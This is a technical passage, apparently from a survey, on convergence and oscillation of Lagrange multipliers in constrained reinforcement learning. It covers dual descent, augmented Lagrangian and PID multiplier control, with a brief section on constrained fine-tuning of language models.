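In an October 2026 preprint, Lu and colleagues remove the coverage assumption by comparing action values instead of policies. The curvature argument needs this assumption because it compares two policies state by state, and $L$ doesn't depend on what a policy would do in a state it never reaches.

Changing $\lambda$ changes the optimal regularized action values in every state by at most the size of the change divided by $1-\gamma$. The best response divides these values by $\tau$ and picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the result, so the logarithm of each probability changes by at most $2/(\tau(1-\gamma))$ times the change in $\lambda$. This limits how quickly the utility can change, and with $m$ constraints the slope of the dual function changes at a rate of at most $m/(\tau(1-\gamma)^3)$. The bound doesn't depend on how often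 the policy visits each state.

The theorem still assumes that the algorithm knows the exact action values in every state. An agent that learns from episodes has to visit a state to estimate the action values there, so it does need to explore.

Lu and colleagues also replace acceleration with a leak in the multiplier, like RPG-PD's, so that $\lambda$ loses a fraction $\beta\mu$ of its value at every step. The leak gives the dual function curvature of at least $\mu$ everywhere, so the multiplier's error shrinks by a fraction of order $\beta\mu$ per step. Because the dual function is smooth, $\beta$ can be of order $\tau$. With $\tau$ and $\mu$ both of order $\varepsilon$, plain gradient descent then also takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps. Once the multiplier settles, the leak leaves a violation of $\mu\lambda$. The example doesn't need the leak, because entropy already gives its dual function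 enough curvature, but entropy can't guarantee this in problems where the best response hardly changes with $\lambda$.

### Replacing the full solve with K policy steps

Solving fully for the policy before every multiplier step is still inconvenient. The multiplier moves only slightly between solves, so the previous policy is close to the new best response. Lu and colleagues therefore take a fixed number $K$ of policy steps from the previous policy before each multiplier step. With $K=1$, the method is an ordinary primal-dual algorithm with one policy step and one multiplier step per iteration.

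Each policy step is an entropy-regularized natural policy gradient step with the largest step size their theory allows. At that step size, the old policy affects the new one only through its action values:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\big(Q_\tau^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)/\tau\big).$$

Let $\ell$ be the largest difference between the log-probabilities of the current policy and those of the best response. The current policy's shortfall in regularized value is $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ times an average KL divergence, which is at most $\ell^2/2$. The next policy depends on the old one only through action values, which include this shortfall discounted by $\gamma$. Dividing by $\tau$ in the exponent cancels the $\tau$ in the shortfall, so

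$$\ell_{\text{new}}\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\ell_{\text{old}}^2.$$

Small errors therefore shrink quickly. At $\gamma=0.5$, an error of 0.1 falls to at most 0.01 after one step and 0.0001 after two. At $\gamma=0.9$ the factor is 9, so an error of 0.1 falls only to 0.09 and then 0.073. The argument works only once $\ell$ is below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. Lu and colleagues reach that region by solving the first policy problem accurately. The number of steps this takes grows only logarithmically with $1/\varepsilon$.

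The exponent in their main theorem follows from four estimates, ignoring constants and logarithms:

- The surplus in the multiplier update can be of order 1, so $\lambda$ moves by up to order $\beta$ per round. The best response's log-probabilities then move by order $\beta/\tau$.
- After $K$ squarings, the policy's remaining error is of order $(\beta/\tau)^{n}$ with $n=2^K$.
- This error biases every multiplier step. The leak forgets old biases at rate $\beta\mu$, so $\lambda$ ends up off by about $(\beta/\tau)^n/\mu$.
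- The best response reacts to $\lambda$ with sensitivity $1/\tau$, so the final error in reward and utility is about $(\beta/\tau)^n/(\mu\tau)$.

With $\tau=\mu=\varepsilon$, the last quantity is at most $\varepsilon$ if $\beta=\varepsilon^{1+3/n}$. The multiplier needs about $1/(\beta\mu)$ rounds to converge, which gives

$$T\approx\varepsilon^{-(2+3/2^K)}.$$

The preprint's main text gives the movement of $\lambda$ per round as order $\beta\mu$. This seems to be a slip, since only the leak's contribution is proportional to $\mu$ and the appendix proofs use order $\beta$. The theorem's $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ for $K=1$ is consistent with the appendix, whereas the same calculation with order $\beta\mu$ would give $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$.

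| Policy steps per round, $K$ | Exponent | Rounds at $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Total policy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 316,000 | 632,000 |
| 3 | 2.375 | 56,000 | 169,000 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 24,000 | 95,000 |
| 6 | 2.05 | 12,000 | 74,000 |

These counts leave out all constants, so only their ratios are informative. Most of the gain comes from the second and third policy steps, and the total rises again beyond six steps. Without an accurate first policy, Lu and colleagues prove only $\varepsilon^{-5}$ for $K=1$, because the error in that analysis shrinks by a constant factor per round instead of squaring.

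The method with $K=1$ still keeps the multiplier slow, as advised. The policy takes the largest step available, while the multiplier's step is of order $\varepsilon^{2.5}$. The constants make the multiplier even slower, because the proof requires $\beta$ to be at most $\tau(1-\gamma)^3/(8m\gamma)$. With one constraint, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\tau=\mu=0.1$, that is about $10^{-8}$, and the bound on the multiplier's initial error takes 1.6 billion rounds to fall by a factor of $e$. The theorem explains why the method can converge, but its settings are little help in choosing step sizes for a long-horizon task.

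For policies built on $d$ linear features, the preprint's method estimates action values by regression on at most $d(d+1)/2$ state-action pairs. The features alone determine these pairs, so they stay the same throughout training, but the agent would need a simulator that can start from them. The regression error at any other pair is larger by a factor of at most about $1+\sqrt d$. An error of $e$ in the action values becomes an error of about $e/(\tau^2\mu)$ in the final policy's values, so the features must represent action values to within $\varepsilon^4$.

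### Whether the output is a last iterate

After its last round, the algorithm fixes the final multiplier, goes back to the initial policy and takes a logarithmic number of further policy steps. It returns the resulting policy instead of the one from the last round. Ding and colleagues (2023) had distinguished policies produced by such a subroutine from true last iterates, because the guarantee then covers a policy that the training loop never used.

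With the leak, this objection is weak, because the same proof shows that the policy in the loop stays close to the best response in every round, with an error of order $\varepsilon^3$ at the prescribed step size. Once the multiplier has converged, the loop's own policy should therefore meet the guarantee too, so the extra steps are convenient but should not be necessary.

Without the leak, the objection still applies, because the theorem then covers the average of all the multipliers, and the returned policy is a best response to that average. The method still avoids storing a mixture of policies, since it has to average only a few numbers. But the theorem gives no guarantee for the individual policies in the loop, including the current policy if someone stops training and deploys it. The rate is also slower, at $\varepsilon^{-(4+3/2^K)}$.

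### The dual-descent experiments

Lu and colleagues first compare their method at $K=1$ with NPG-PD on a constrained problem with two actions and one state. NPG-PD oscillates, while their method converges to zero reward gap and zero violation.

This experiment tests the entropy bonus more than the tracking argument. With one state, the future value is the same for every action, so the action values differ only by the immediate rewards. A single policy step at the theorem's step size then reaches the best response exactly, so the policy has no lag to correct.

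Their tabular comparison is more informative because the policy can lag behind. They solve the first policy problem with 50 steps, then run their method with $K=1$ and a leak, and compare it with five others, including RPG-PD, the accelerated method of Ying and colleagues, and Moskovitz and colleagues' ReLOAD, which uses optimistic gradients for both players. Their method converges fastest and doesn't oscillate. They tuned every method by grid search and kept settings whose final policy violated the constraint by at most 0.001. This favours runs that happen to end well and makes it hard to tell how sensitive each method is to its settings, which matters at least as much as speed for a method meant to replace hand-tuned primal-dual training.

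### Penalizing the violation

The augmented Lagrangian method also solves for the policy before moving the multiplier, but it uses a different source of curvature. It subtracts a multiple of the squared violation from the Lagrangian. In the example, with penalty strength $c$ and while the multiplier is active, the policy maximizes

$$p+\lambda\big(\tfrac12-p\big)-\tfrac c2\big(\tfrac12-p\big)^2.$$

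The last term gives the objective curvature $-c$ in $p$, so the best response is unique. At the correct multiplier, $\lambda=1$, the best response is $p=1/2$, because the penalty is zero at that policy. This uniqueness resolves the scalarization fallacy in this case. Unlike entropy or a leak, the added term doesn't move the solution.

After solving for the policy, the standard method raises $\lambda$ by $c$ times the violation. With $c=2$ and $\lambda$ starting at 0, the first solve gives "always A", whose violation of $1/2$ raises $\lambda$ to 1. The second solve then gives $p=1/2$. Re-centring the multiplier's quadratic term at its latest value, as in the previous section, is the same method with $c=1/\tau$. The policy responds to $\lambda$ plus $c$ times the current violation, which has the form of a proportional-integral controller.

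The policy problem is now harder because the penalty is not linear in the occupancy measure, so no fixed reward function represents it and ordinary dynamic programming can't solve the problem directly. Müller and colleagues (2023) use the Frank-Wolfe method, which replaces the objective with its linear approximation at the current occupancy measure. Maximizing that approximation means solving an ordinary MDP. The algorithm moves the occupancy measure part of the way towards that solution, then repeats. In the example at $\lambda=1$, starting from "always A", the policy that maximizes the approximation is "always B", and moving halfway there gives $p=1/2$.

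Their agent learns an unknown CMDP, so it solves each policy problem in an optimistic model that also allows for uncertainty in the transitions. Their proof needs every such model to leave the known safe policy some margin. To ensure this, the agent first plays the safe policy repeatedly, much as a racing car might start with slow laps well inside the track. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of these episodes is the larger of

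$$\frac{S^2AH^3}{(1-\nu)\xi}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{NSAH^4}{(1-\nu)^2\xi^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the episode length, $N$ is the largest number of possible next states, $\xi$ is the safe policy's margin and $\nu$ is the fraction of it that must remain. For $S=A=H=N=5$ and $\xi=\nu=1/2$, the second expression is 1.25 million. The phase doesn't grow with the length of the run, so it leaves the $\sqrt K$ regret over $K$ episodes intact, but it could easily outlast a practical experiment.

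*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) instead solves the policy problem with policy gradients. At the current policy, the gradient of the augmented objective equals that of an ordinary MDP whose weight on utility is $\lambda$ plus $c$ times the violation, or zero if that sum is negative. Standard tools can therefore estimate the gradient, although the weight changes whenever the policy does. The paper's tabular method, PQA-ALM, adds a multiple of the action values to the action probabilities in each state and projects the result back to valid probabilities.

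The proof uses the fact that the augmented problem is concave in the occupancy measure. The outer loop takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds, and round $t$ requires solving its policy problem to an accuracy of order $1/t^2$. After $k$ steps, the policy method's error is of order $1/k$, so round $t$ takes about $t^2$ steps. Summing over all rounds gives about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ steps.

The stated number of outer rounds is probably too high. For a fixed CMDP, the original dual function is the maximum of finitely many straight lines, one for each deterministic policy. With one constraint and exact solves, each round moves $\lambda$ by at least $c$ times the smallest non-zero slope until the minimum is within one step, so $\lambda$ reaches the minimum after finitely many rounds. A larger $c$ reduces the number of rounds but makes the policy problem harder for gradient methods.

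The more serious limitation is that the policy method's bound depends on how well the starting distribution covers the states. The bound grows as $1/\rho_{\min}^2$, where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest starting probability of any state. With 1,000 equally likely starting states, that factor is a million. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence as a main limitation.

Lu and colleagues tested the augmented Lagrangian method on a constrained version of Cliff World, a small grid navigation task. PQA-ALM, RPG-PD and the dual method of Ying and colleagues all converged without noticeable oscillation. ReLOAD oscillated before converging, and the regularized method of Müller and colleagues (2024) didn't reach the optimal policy. With 60 features instead of a full table, the augmented Lagrangian method again converged, while ReLOAD and the linear version of RPG-PD did poorly. Lu and colleagues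 selected settings by their final reward gap among runs that met the constraint, so these results share the limitation of the October comparison. The results still suggest that RPG-PD's poor worst-case exponent is a weak predictor of its behaviour on small problems.

### Comparing the rates

The October preprint's table of earlier guarantees wrongly lists RPG-PD as requiring coverage of all states for tabular policies, though not for policies built on linear features. The distinction is odd because a table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair. Ding and colleagues (2023) say they don't need the assumption, and their proof supports this. Its potential function weights each state by how often the regularized solution visits it, so states that the solution never visits have zero weight, and no step divides by a starting probability.

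Lu and colleagues present all the rates as numbers of policy gradient evaluations, but the rates aren't comparable because the one for Mondal and Aggarwal's PDR-ANPG counts samples, whereas the dual-descent rates assume exact values. An exponent of 3.5 is therefore not an improvement on PDR-ANPG's 4. The preprint also has a different condition on approximation error. It requires a maximum error of $\varepsilon^4$ in the action values, while PDR-ANPG requires a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^6$, which corresponds to a typical error of $\varepsilon^3$.

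The table below gives the number of steps needed to bring both the reward gap and the violation to order $\varepsilon$. It omits logarithmic factors that multiply powers of $\varepsilon$, and all rows except the last assume exact values. "Coverage" means either that episodes can start in every state or that every policy reaches every state.

| Method | Steps | Constraints | Coverage | Main conditions |
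|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated dual descent | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | several | needed | accurate policy solve in each round |
| Dual bisection | $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | one | needed | accurate policy solve in each round |
| Gladin and colleagues' method | $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | several | needed | accurate policy solves; very small $\varepsilon$ |
| Dual descent with a leak | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | several | not needed | accurate policy solve in each round |
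| The same with $K$ policy steps | $\varepsilon^{-(2+3/2^K)}$ | several | not needed | accurate first policy |
| The same with $K=1$, any first policy | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | several | not needed | very small multiplier step |
| PQA-ALM | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | several | needed | increasingly accurate policy solves |
| RPG-PD | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | one | not needed | minimum probability for every action |
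| Müller and colleagues (2024) | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | several | not needed | episodes of fixed length |
| C-PG, tabular | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | several | needed | gradient domination, possibly with a tiny constant |
| ReLOAD | no rate | several | not needed | theory in occupancy measures |
| PDR-ANPG | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples | one | not needed | Fisher matrix bounded away from zero |

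## Oscillation in neural-network training and control of the multiplier

In the two-action example, the policy oscillates because the policy and the multiplier each update in response to the other. Deep reinforcement learning adds other possible causes. The agent estimates its constraint value from a limited number of episodes, some of which began under older policies, and a large multiplier step can move the policy from one extreme to the other. An oscillating cost curve alone is therefore weak evidence of rotation.

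### Tests for rotation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trained a simulated four-legged robot under a cost limit. With the standard update of the multiplier λ, the cost and λ oscillated throughout training, with λ lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle. A developer can look for the same lag in a training log, where λ should peak just as the violation falls to zero.

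This test is easy to pass because λ is a running sum of violations. Any regular swing in the violation therefore produces the same lag, even if λ has no effect on the policy.

The developer can learn more by restarting from a checkpoint with λ frozen at its recent average, which breaks the loop. If the cycle stops, the loop was driving it, though the policy may then drift to an extreme, as it does in the example unless λ is exactly 1. If the cycle continues, the cause lies in the policy's own learning, for example too large a policy step.

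The period of the oscillation also helps identify its cause. Small cycles in the example have a period proportional to $1/\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2}$, where $\eta_1$ is the policy's step size and $\eta_2$ is the multiplier's, so quadrupling the multiplier's step size should halve the period. Other mechanisms produce periods that scale differently.

| Mechanism | Period with $\eta_2$ four times as large | Effect of freezing λ |
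|---|---|---|
| Rotation with small swings | half | cycle stops |
| Rotation with a softmax policy near its extremes | a quarter | cycle stops |
| Fast policy that reacts after a fixed delay | unchanged | cycle stops |
| Unstable policy learning | no systematic change | cycle continues |

The second row describes the NPG-PD run with its 400-round cycles. The policy stays near "always A" or "always B" for most of each cycle, and λ must move a fixed distance at a speed proportional to $\eta_2$. For the third row, suppose the policy jumps to its best response $L$ updates late. λ then rises for $L$ updates after passing 1, takes another $L$ to return to 1, and then falls below 1 and returns in the same way, so the full cycle takes $4L$ updates whatever the step size.

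Varying the multiplier's step is better than varying the policy's, because the nominal policy step can be misleading. For example, Stooke and colleagues divide the policy gradient by $1+\lambda$ to stop a large multiplier from causing huge policy updates.

Noise and rotation can also sustain oscillation together. A loop with some damping would settle without noise, but noisy estimates keep disturbing it, so it continues to oscillate at its natural period. In that case, four times as many episodes per update should halve the size of the swings and leave the period unchanged.

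Oscillation also depends on the threshold, and Moskovitz and colleagues observe that extreme thresholds seldom cause it. For example, if the limit on a non-negative cost is zero, the violation can never be negative, so λ never falls and cannot cycle. If a run still oscillates under such a limit, the multiplier is probably not the cause.

The evidence from deep reinforcement learning fits rotation reasonably well. When Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate, the cost swings became faster and smaller. The example predicts both effects. For a given starting error in λ, the swing in $p$ is $\sqrt{\eta_1/\eta_2}$ times that error, so a larger $\eta_2$ shrinks it. But Stooke and colleagues didn't freeze the multiplier or measure how the period scales, so the size of each contribution remains unknown.

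Their settings allow an estimate of the delay. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and each update collects 128 steps from each of 104 parallel simulations. An episode that ends in the current batch therefore began about eight updates ago, and its costs are about four updates old on average. In the example, a delay of $k$ updates makes the cycle grow by a factor of about $e^{k\pi\eta}$ per turn, with $\eta=\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2}$. For a cycle of 500 updates and $k=4$, that is 17% growth per turn. The delay alone could sustain a cycle against weak damping, but it would do so by amplifying the rotation.

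### The multiplier as a controller

Stooke and colleagues treat constrained training as a control problem. A controller measures the error, which is how far a system is from its target, and adjusts an input to reduce it, as a thermostat does with heating. Here the system is the learning policy, the error is the constraint violation $v_t=b-V_u^{\pi_t}(\rho)$, and the input is the multiplier λ.

The standard multiplier update is integral control, because it sets λ in proportion to the sum of past errors. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds two terms:

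$$\lambda_t=\Big[K_I\sum_{j\le t}v_j+K_P\,v_t+K_D\,[v_t-v_{t-1}]_+\Big]_+.$$

The gains $K_I$, $K_P$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term, and $K_I$ is the old multiplier step size $\eta_2$. Stooke and colleagues also keep the running sum from going below zero, so a long safe period doesn't leave the controller slow to react to the next violation.

With only the first two terms, the two-action example in continuous time becomes

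$$x''+\eta_1K_P\,x'+\eta_1K_I\,x=0,$$

which is the equation of a spring with friction. The integral term is the spring and sets the period. The proportional term supplies the friction, because λ now falls as soon as the violation starts to shrink instead of waiting for it to reach zero. Stooke and colleagues prove this for general objectives and constraints. The proportional term adds a positive semidefinite matrix to the damping, so it can increase the damping in some directions and never reduces it in any.

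The integral term is still necessary. With proportional control alone, holding λ at 1 in the example requires a constant violation of $1/K_P$, the same bias that a quadratic penalty produces.

The derivative term has a different effect. In the example it multiplies the $x''$ term by $1+\eta_1K_D$ while the cost is rising, which adds inertia. λ reacts at once to a rise in cost, so the policy approaches the limit more slowly and its first overshoot is smaller. After that the swings keep their size. (The implementation by Stooke and colleagues smooths the cost and compares values 15 updates apart. Over so long an interval the difference partly tracks the violation itself, so it provides some friction as well.)

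### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller in Safety Gym, where simulated robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards. The robots range from a simple point to a walker with 12 joints. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

On one button-pressing task, the integral-only controller with $K_I=0.01$ oscillated at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding $K_P=1$ damped the oscillation at all four limits and kept the reward high. On a harder navigation task with a limit of 50, $K_I$ was varied over several orders of magnitude. Both $K_P=0.25$ and $K_P=1$ reduced most of the oscillation to the noise level once $K_I$ exceeded $10^{-4}$, and returns stayed fairly high while $K_I$ was below $10^{-1}$.

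The summary measure adds up only the positive constraint violations over training, so periods below the limit don't offset periods above it. On this measure, proportional control did better in all four environments for $K_I$ below $10^{-1}$. Each point averages only four runs, but the advantage holds over a wide range of settings, so it is unlikely to come from lucky tuning.

A large integral gain can also remove the visible oscillation in cost, but it lowers the reward. With $K_I=0.1$ and no proportional term, cost stayed close to its limit while the multiplier jumped between its extremes, so the policy kept switching between pursuing reward and avoiding cost. With $K_I=0.001$ and proportional control, the multiplier was fairly steady and the agent could pursue reward at every update. Smoothed cost curves hide this difference, so plotting the raw multiplier as well is useful.

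The derivative term removed the overshoot that remained under the other two controllers. It also slowed the rise in cost when the experimenters relaxed the limit during training, which would give someone supervising a live system more time to intervene.

Controllers still need tuning, and all their gains have to grow in proportion to the rewards, as $\lambda^\star$ does. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so $\lambda=1$ always gives the two equal influence. On the simplest navigation task, this made the learning curves nearly identical across reward scales of 0.1, 1 and 10.

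### When correcting one player is enough

These results seem to conflict with a lemma by Moskovitz and colleagues, which states that for some convex-concave payoffs, no combination of one optimistic and one plain player converges in the last iterate. The lemma is their reason for using optimistic gradients for both players in ReLOAD, rather than only for the multiplier. They suggest that it may be connected to the lack of a last-iterate guarantee for PID control.

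The proof, in the paper's appendix, uses the payoff $xy$ and the updates

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-2\eta y_t+\eta y_{t-1},\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

Both players use old values, so the updates are simultaneous. The eigenvalues $\mu$ solve $\mu^3-2\mu^2+(1+2\eta^2)\mu-\eta^2=0$. Their product is $\eta^2$, and the only real eigenvalue lies between 0 and $\eta^2$, so the complex pair must have a squared magnitude above 1. The lemma is therefore correct for every step size, but the divergence is slow when $\eta$ is small, because the squared magnitude is then about $1+\eta^4$. At $\eta=0.1$, the distance from the solution takes about 13,900 steps to double, compared with 139 for plain gradient play.

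To see what happens with a stronger correction, we can add κ times the latest change in violation to the multiplier step in the two-action example:

$$y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t+\kappa\eta\,(x_t-x_{t-1}),\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t.$$

With $\kappa=1$, this is one-sided optimism. For small steps, the squared distance changes by a factor of about $1+(1-\kappa)\eta^2$ per round, so $\kappa=1$ roughly cancels the outward spiral and a noticeably larger $\kappa$ damps it. If the players take turns, there is no outward drift to cancel, and this factor is exactly $1-\kappa\eta^2$ until $\kappa$ is large enough to stop the oscillation. In that case $\kappa=1$ is enough to shrink the distance, by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\eta^2}$ per round.

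| κ | Simultaneous, $\eta=0.1$ | Alternating, $\eta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | doubles in 139 steps | bounded cycle |
| 1 | doubles in about 13,900 steps | halves in 138 steps |
| 2 | halves in 138 steps | halves in 69 steps |
| 10 | halves in 13 steps | halves in 13 steps |
| 50 | halves in 34 steps | halves in 34 steps |

More generally, if the multiplier uses constraint values that are $k$ updates old, the squared factor is about

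$$1+(k-\kappa)\eta^2.$$

The correction damps the cycle if κ exceeds the delay. Simultaneous play has a delay of one update, so the lemma's $\kappa=1$ is the borderline case. When both players are optimistic, each contributes one unit of correction, which gives the $1-\eta^2$ of the ordinary optimistic gradient.

PID control is far from this borderline. Stooke and colleagues update the multiplier first and then use its new value to update the policy, so their updates alternate in form, although old episodes add a delay of perhaps four updates. Their κ is $K_P/K_I$, which for $K_P=1$ is 100 at $K_I=0.01$ and 1,000 at $K_I=0.001$.

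Setting the two gains separately matters most when the multiplier updates slowly. The friction in the example depends on $\eta_1K_P$ and not on $K_I$. With a policy step of 0.1 and a multiplier step of 0.001, one-sided optimism with alternating updates has $K_P=0.001$ and takes about 13,900 steps to halve the distance. Raising $K_P$ to 0.1 reduces that to 138 steps without increasing $K_I$.

The last row of the table shows the effect of too much friction. At $\eta=0.1$ with alternating updates, the oscillation disappears at $\kappa=19$. At larger $\kappa$, the policy gets close to the constraint quickly, but λ then approaches its correct value slowly because the remaining violation is so small.

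### Proportional control as an augmented Lagrangian

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives another explanation of why this works by showing that proportional-integral (PI) control of the multiplier amounts to gradient play on the augmented Lagrangian.

With penalty strength $c$, the policy responds to the effective multiplier $m_t=\lambda_t+c\,v_t$. If λ then moves by $\eta_2v_{t+1}$, the effective multiplier changes by

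$$m_{t+1}-m_t=\eta_2v_{t+1}+c\,(v_{t+1}-v_t),$$

which is the PI update with $K_I=\eta_2$ and $K_P=c$. From matching starting values, both methods therefore produce the same sequence of policies. Since they feed the policy the same gradients, this also holds if the policy uses Adam, the usual adaptive optimizer for neural networks.

The match is exact for equality constraints. For inequality constraints, the two methods project the multiplier to non-negative values at different points, so their paths can differ. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the two methods have the same stable solutions, provided every inequality constraint that holds with equality has a positive multiplier. After a constraint stops binding, the PI multiplier can fall to zero in finitely many steps, while the augmented version multiplies it by $1-\eta_2/c$ at each step.

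The penalty also helps with policies that can't represent every behaviour. The agent described earlier must choose A twice to earn its reward, and it chooses A with the same probability $p$ each time. Its Lagrangian has curvature $+2$, which pushes plain gradient play away from the solution. A proportional gain $K_P$ adds curvature $-K_P$. With small steps, the method converges if $K_P$ is above 2, and if the step sizes are also equal, it converges without oscillating at $K_P=4$.

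Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove more generally that, for every isolated local solution that meets standard regularity conditions, a large enough proportional gain and small enough step sizes make the method converge at a linear rate from nearby starting points. The local dynamics stop oscillating above some finite gain. The required gain depends on the solution, which isn't known in advance, and a very large gain makes the problem ill-conditioned. They suggest borrowing schedules from augmented Lagrangian methods, which raise the penalty when constraint violations aren't falling fast enough.

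Softmax policies fit these conditions poorly, because they would need infinite weights to match a solution that is deterministic in most states. The theorem supports the mechanism, but it doesn't guarantee last-iterate convergence for the neural-network policies in Safety Gym.

The equivalence also requires a single policy step per multiplier step. If the policy takes several steps, only the first uses the right effective multiplier, and the rest perform gradient ascent on the plain Lagrangian with λ fixed. In the example with curvature $+2$, many such steps take $p$ to 0 or 1 for any value of $K_P$. An explicit penalty avoids this because each policy step recomputes the violation. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien therefore recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian for training with several policy steps per multiplier step.

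Stooke and colleagues took eight PPO gradient steps per controller update, so the theorem does not cover their experiments. Eight small steps may behave much like one larger step, which would explain why the damping persisted.

### Noise, momentum and overshoot

Proportional control passes measurement noise directly to the policy. An integral controller with a small gain averages the noise over many updates, but a proportional gain of $K_P=1$ turns an error of 0.1 in the estimated violation into an error of 0.1 in λ.

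Some proportional control still helps. In the two-action example with alternating updates, $\eta=0.1$ and independent gradient errors of size 0.1, the typical error in $p$ levels off at about 0.10 for $\kappa=1$, 0.04 for $\kappa=14$ and 0.06 for $\kappa=50$. At moderate strength, the added damping removes more of the accumulated noise than the proportional term introduces.

Smoothing the measured violation reduces the noise further but adds delay. Stooke and colleagues use a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value at each update. This cuts independent noise to 16% of its original size but lags by 19 updates on average. In the example, the smoothed proportional term keeps about 96% of its damping if a cycle takes 630 updates, but only 23% if it takes 63. The smoothing window should therefore be much shorter than the cycle.

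Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, build the moving average into a controller called νPI, where ν is the fraction of the old average that it keeps. With $\nu=0$ and equal gains, νPI is the optimistic gradient for one player. They also prove that ordinary momentum on the multiplier is a special case of νPI with a negative proportional gain. For momentum β, the ratio $K_P/K_I$ is $-\beta/(1-\beta)$, which is $-9$ at the common setting of 0.9. In the example, momentum at this setting amplifies a small cycle as strongly as a nine-update delay would. Using a standard optimizer with momentum for λ may cause much of the oscillation that the controller then has to remove.

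Their experiments test constrained training outside reinforcement learning, where constraints can be measured more accurately. In one, they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, on two classes of flowers. Every method that didn't diverge classified the data perfectly, but only νPI reached the correct multipliers within 5,000 steps, and only with a proportional gain of at least 1. This is a clean test of damping because the correct multipliers are known and each method used its best settings from a grid search.

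On a fairness task, a small network had to give positive predictions at equal rates across ten demographic groups. Plain gradient ascent on the multipliers worked well. All the constrained runs ended with a maximum violation of about 1.7%, compared with 20% without constraints. νPI with $\nu=0.99$ reduced the violation faster and reached 92.4% training accuracy, against 89% for gradient ascent. νPI was unstable without smoothing.

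A third task required each layer of an image classifier to use no more than 30% of its units. The usual problem was a single large overshoot. The network starts too dense, so the multipliers build up while it shrinks, and they keep pruning after it has met the limit.

| Multiplier update | Violation across layers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −27.8 to −5.2 | 92.0% | 84.1% |
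| Reset to zero when satisfied | 0.0 to 1.2 | 95.0% | 85.3% |
| νPI, $K_P=8$ | −1.7 to 0.1 | 95.1% | 86.2% |

Negative numbers mean that a layer is smaller than the limit requires. Reinforcement learning can produce the same overshoot if an agent violates its constraint for a long time early in training. A single overshoot and a repeating cycle both come from the running sum, but a run may show only the overshoot if the policy's own curvature damps later swings. In the experiments, too large a proportional gain also left the network slightly above its size limit at the end of training, as expected if λ was still rising slowly.

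### Mixed evidence from other safe-learning studies

Proportional control doesn't always improve safety. *Saute RL* (2022), which introduced Sootla and colleagues' state-augmentation method, reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after much tuning. On a driving task, both averaged a task score of 2.91 during training. The PID version had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for the ordinary method.

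These numbers show that damping the multiplier does not protect against rare episodes with very high costs. The constraint limits only the expected total cost, so even a perfectly converged policy may have costs spread widely around that total. The numbers don't measure oscillation directly, because a steady policy and a cycling one can have the same average cost.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses active disturbance rejection control, which estimates the part of the change in cost that the controller's simple model leaves out and compensates for it. This disturbance, for example, could be the rise in cost as a robot learns to move faster. The standard Lagrangian and PID updates have the form of special cases of this method. The paper reports less oscillation in simulation but no tests on physical robots.

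*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses constraints that apply in each state, so a network has to supply a separate multiplier for every state. Its method, SAC-ALaM, adds the quadratic penalty explicitly and trains the multiplier network by regression towards target values. Across eight tasks, SAC-ALaM had fewer violations in training than earlier methods, including one that trains the multiplier network by plain gradient ascent. SAC-ALaM differs from that method in both the penalty and the multiplier training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. An explicit penalty is a sensible choice here because the multiplier update interval is 200, far from the single-step setting in which proportional control and a penalty are equivalent.

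### Constrained fine-tuning of language models

A developer might fine-tune a language model to be helpful while using a multiplier on a harmfulness score to keep that score below a limit. The controller experiments described so far used robots, small classifiers and an image network, so they are only indirect evidence about multipliers in language-model training. Unlike those experiments, fine-tuning usually includes a penalty, with weight β, on the KL divergence between the new model and the original one. This penalty damps oscillation much as an entropy bonus does.

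Suppose the original model in the two-action example picks A half the time, and training uses the multiplicative update. Near the solution, the policy then converges without oscillating if $\eta_2/\eta_1\le\beta^2$. At $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier's step size can be at most a hundredth of the policy's. With a larger multiplier step, the oscillations still decay, but the policy overshoots before settling. A proportional gain of $4\beta$ would add as much damping as the KL penalty does, without pulling the policy any closer to the original model. Plain optimism would add very little damping, because its proportional gain is only $\eta_2$.

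The KL penalty also makes it possible to find the multiplier before training, in what one could call a one-shot dual method. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the best policy at a given λ is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda u(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

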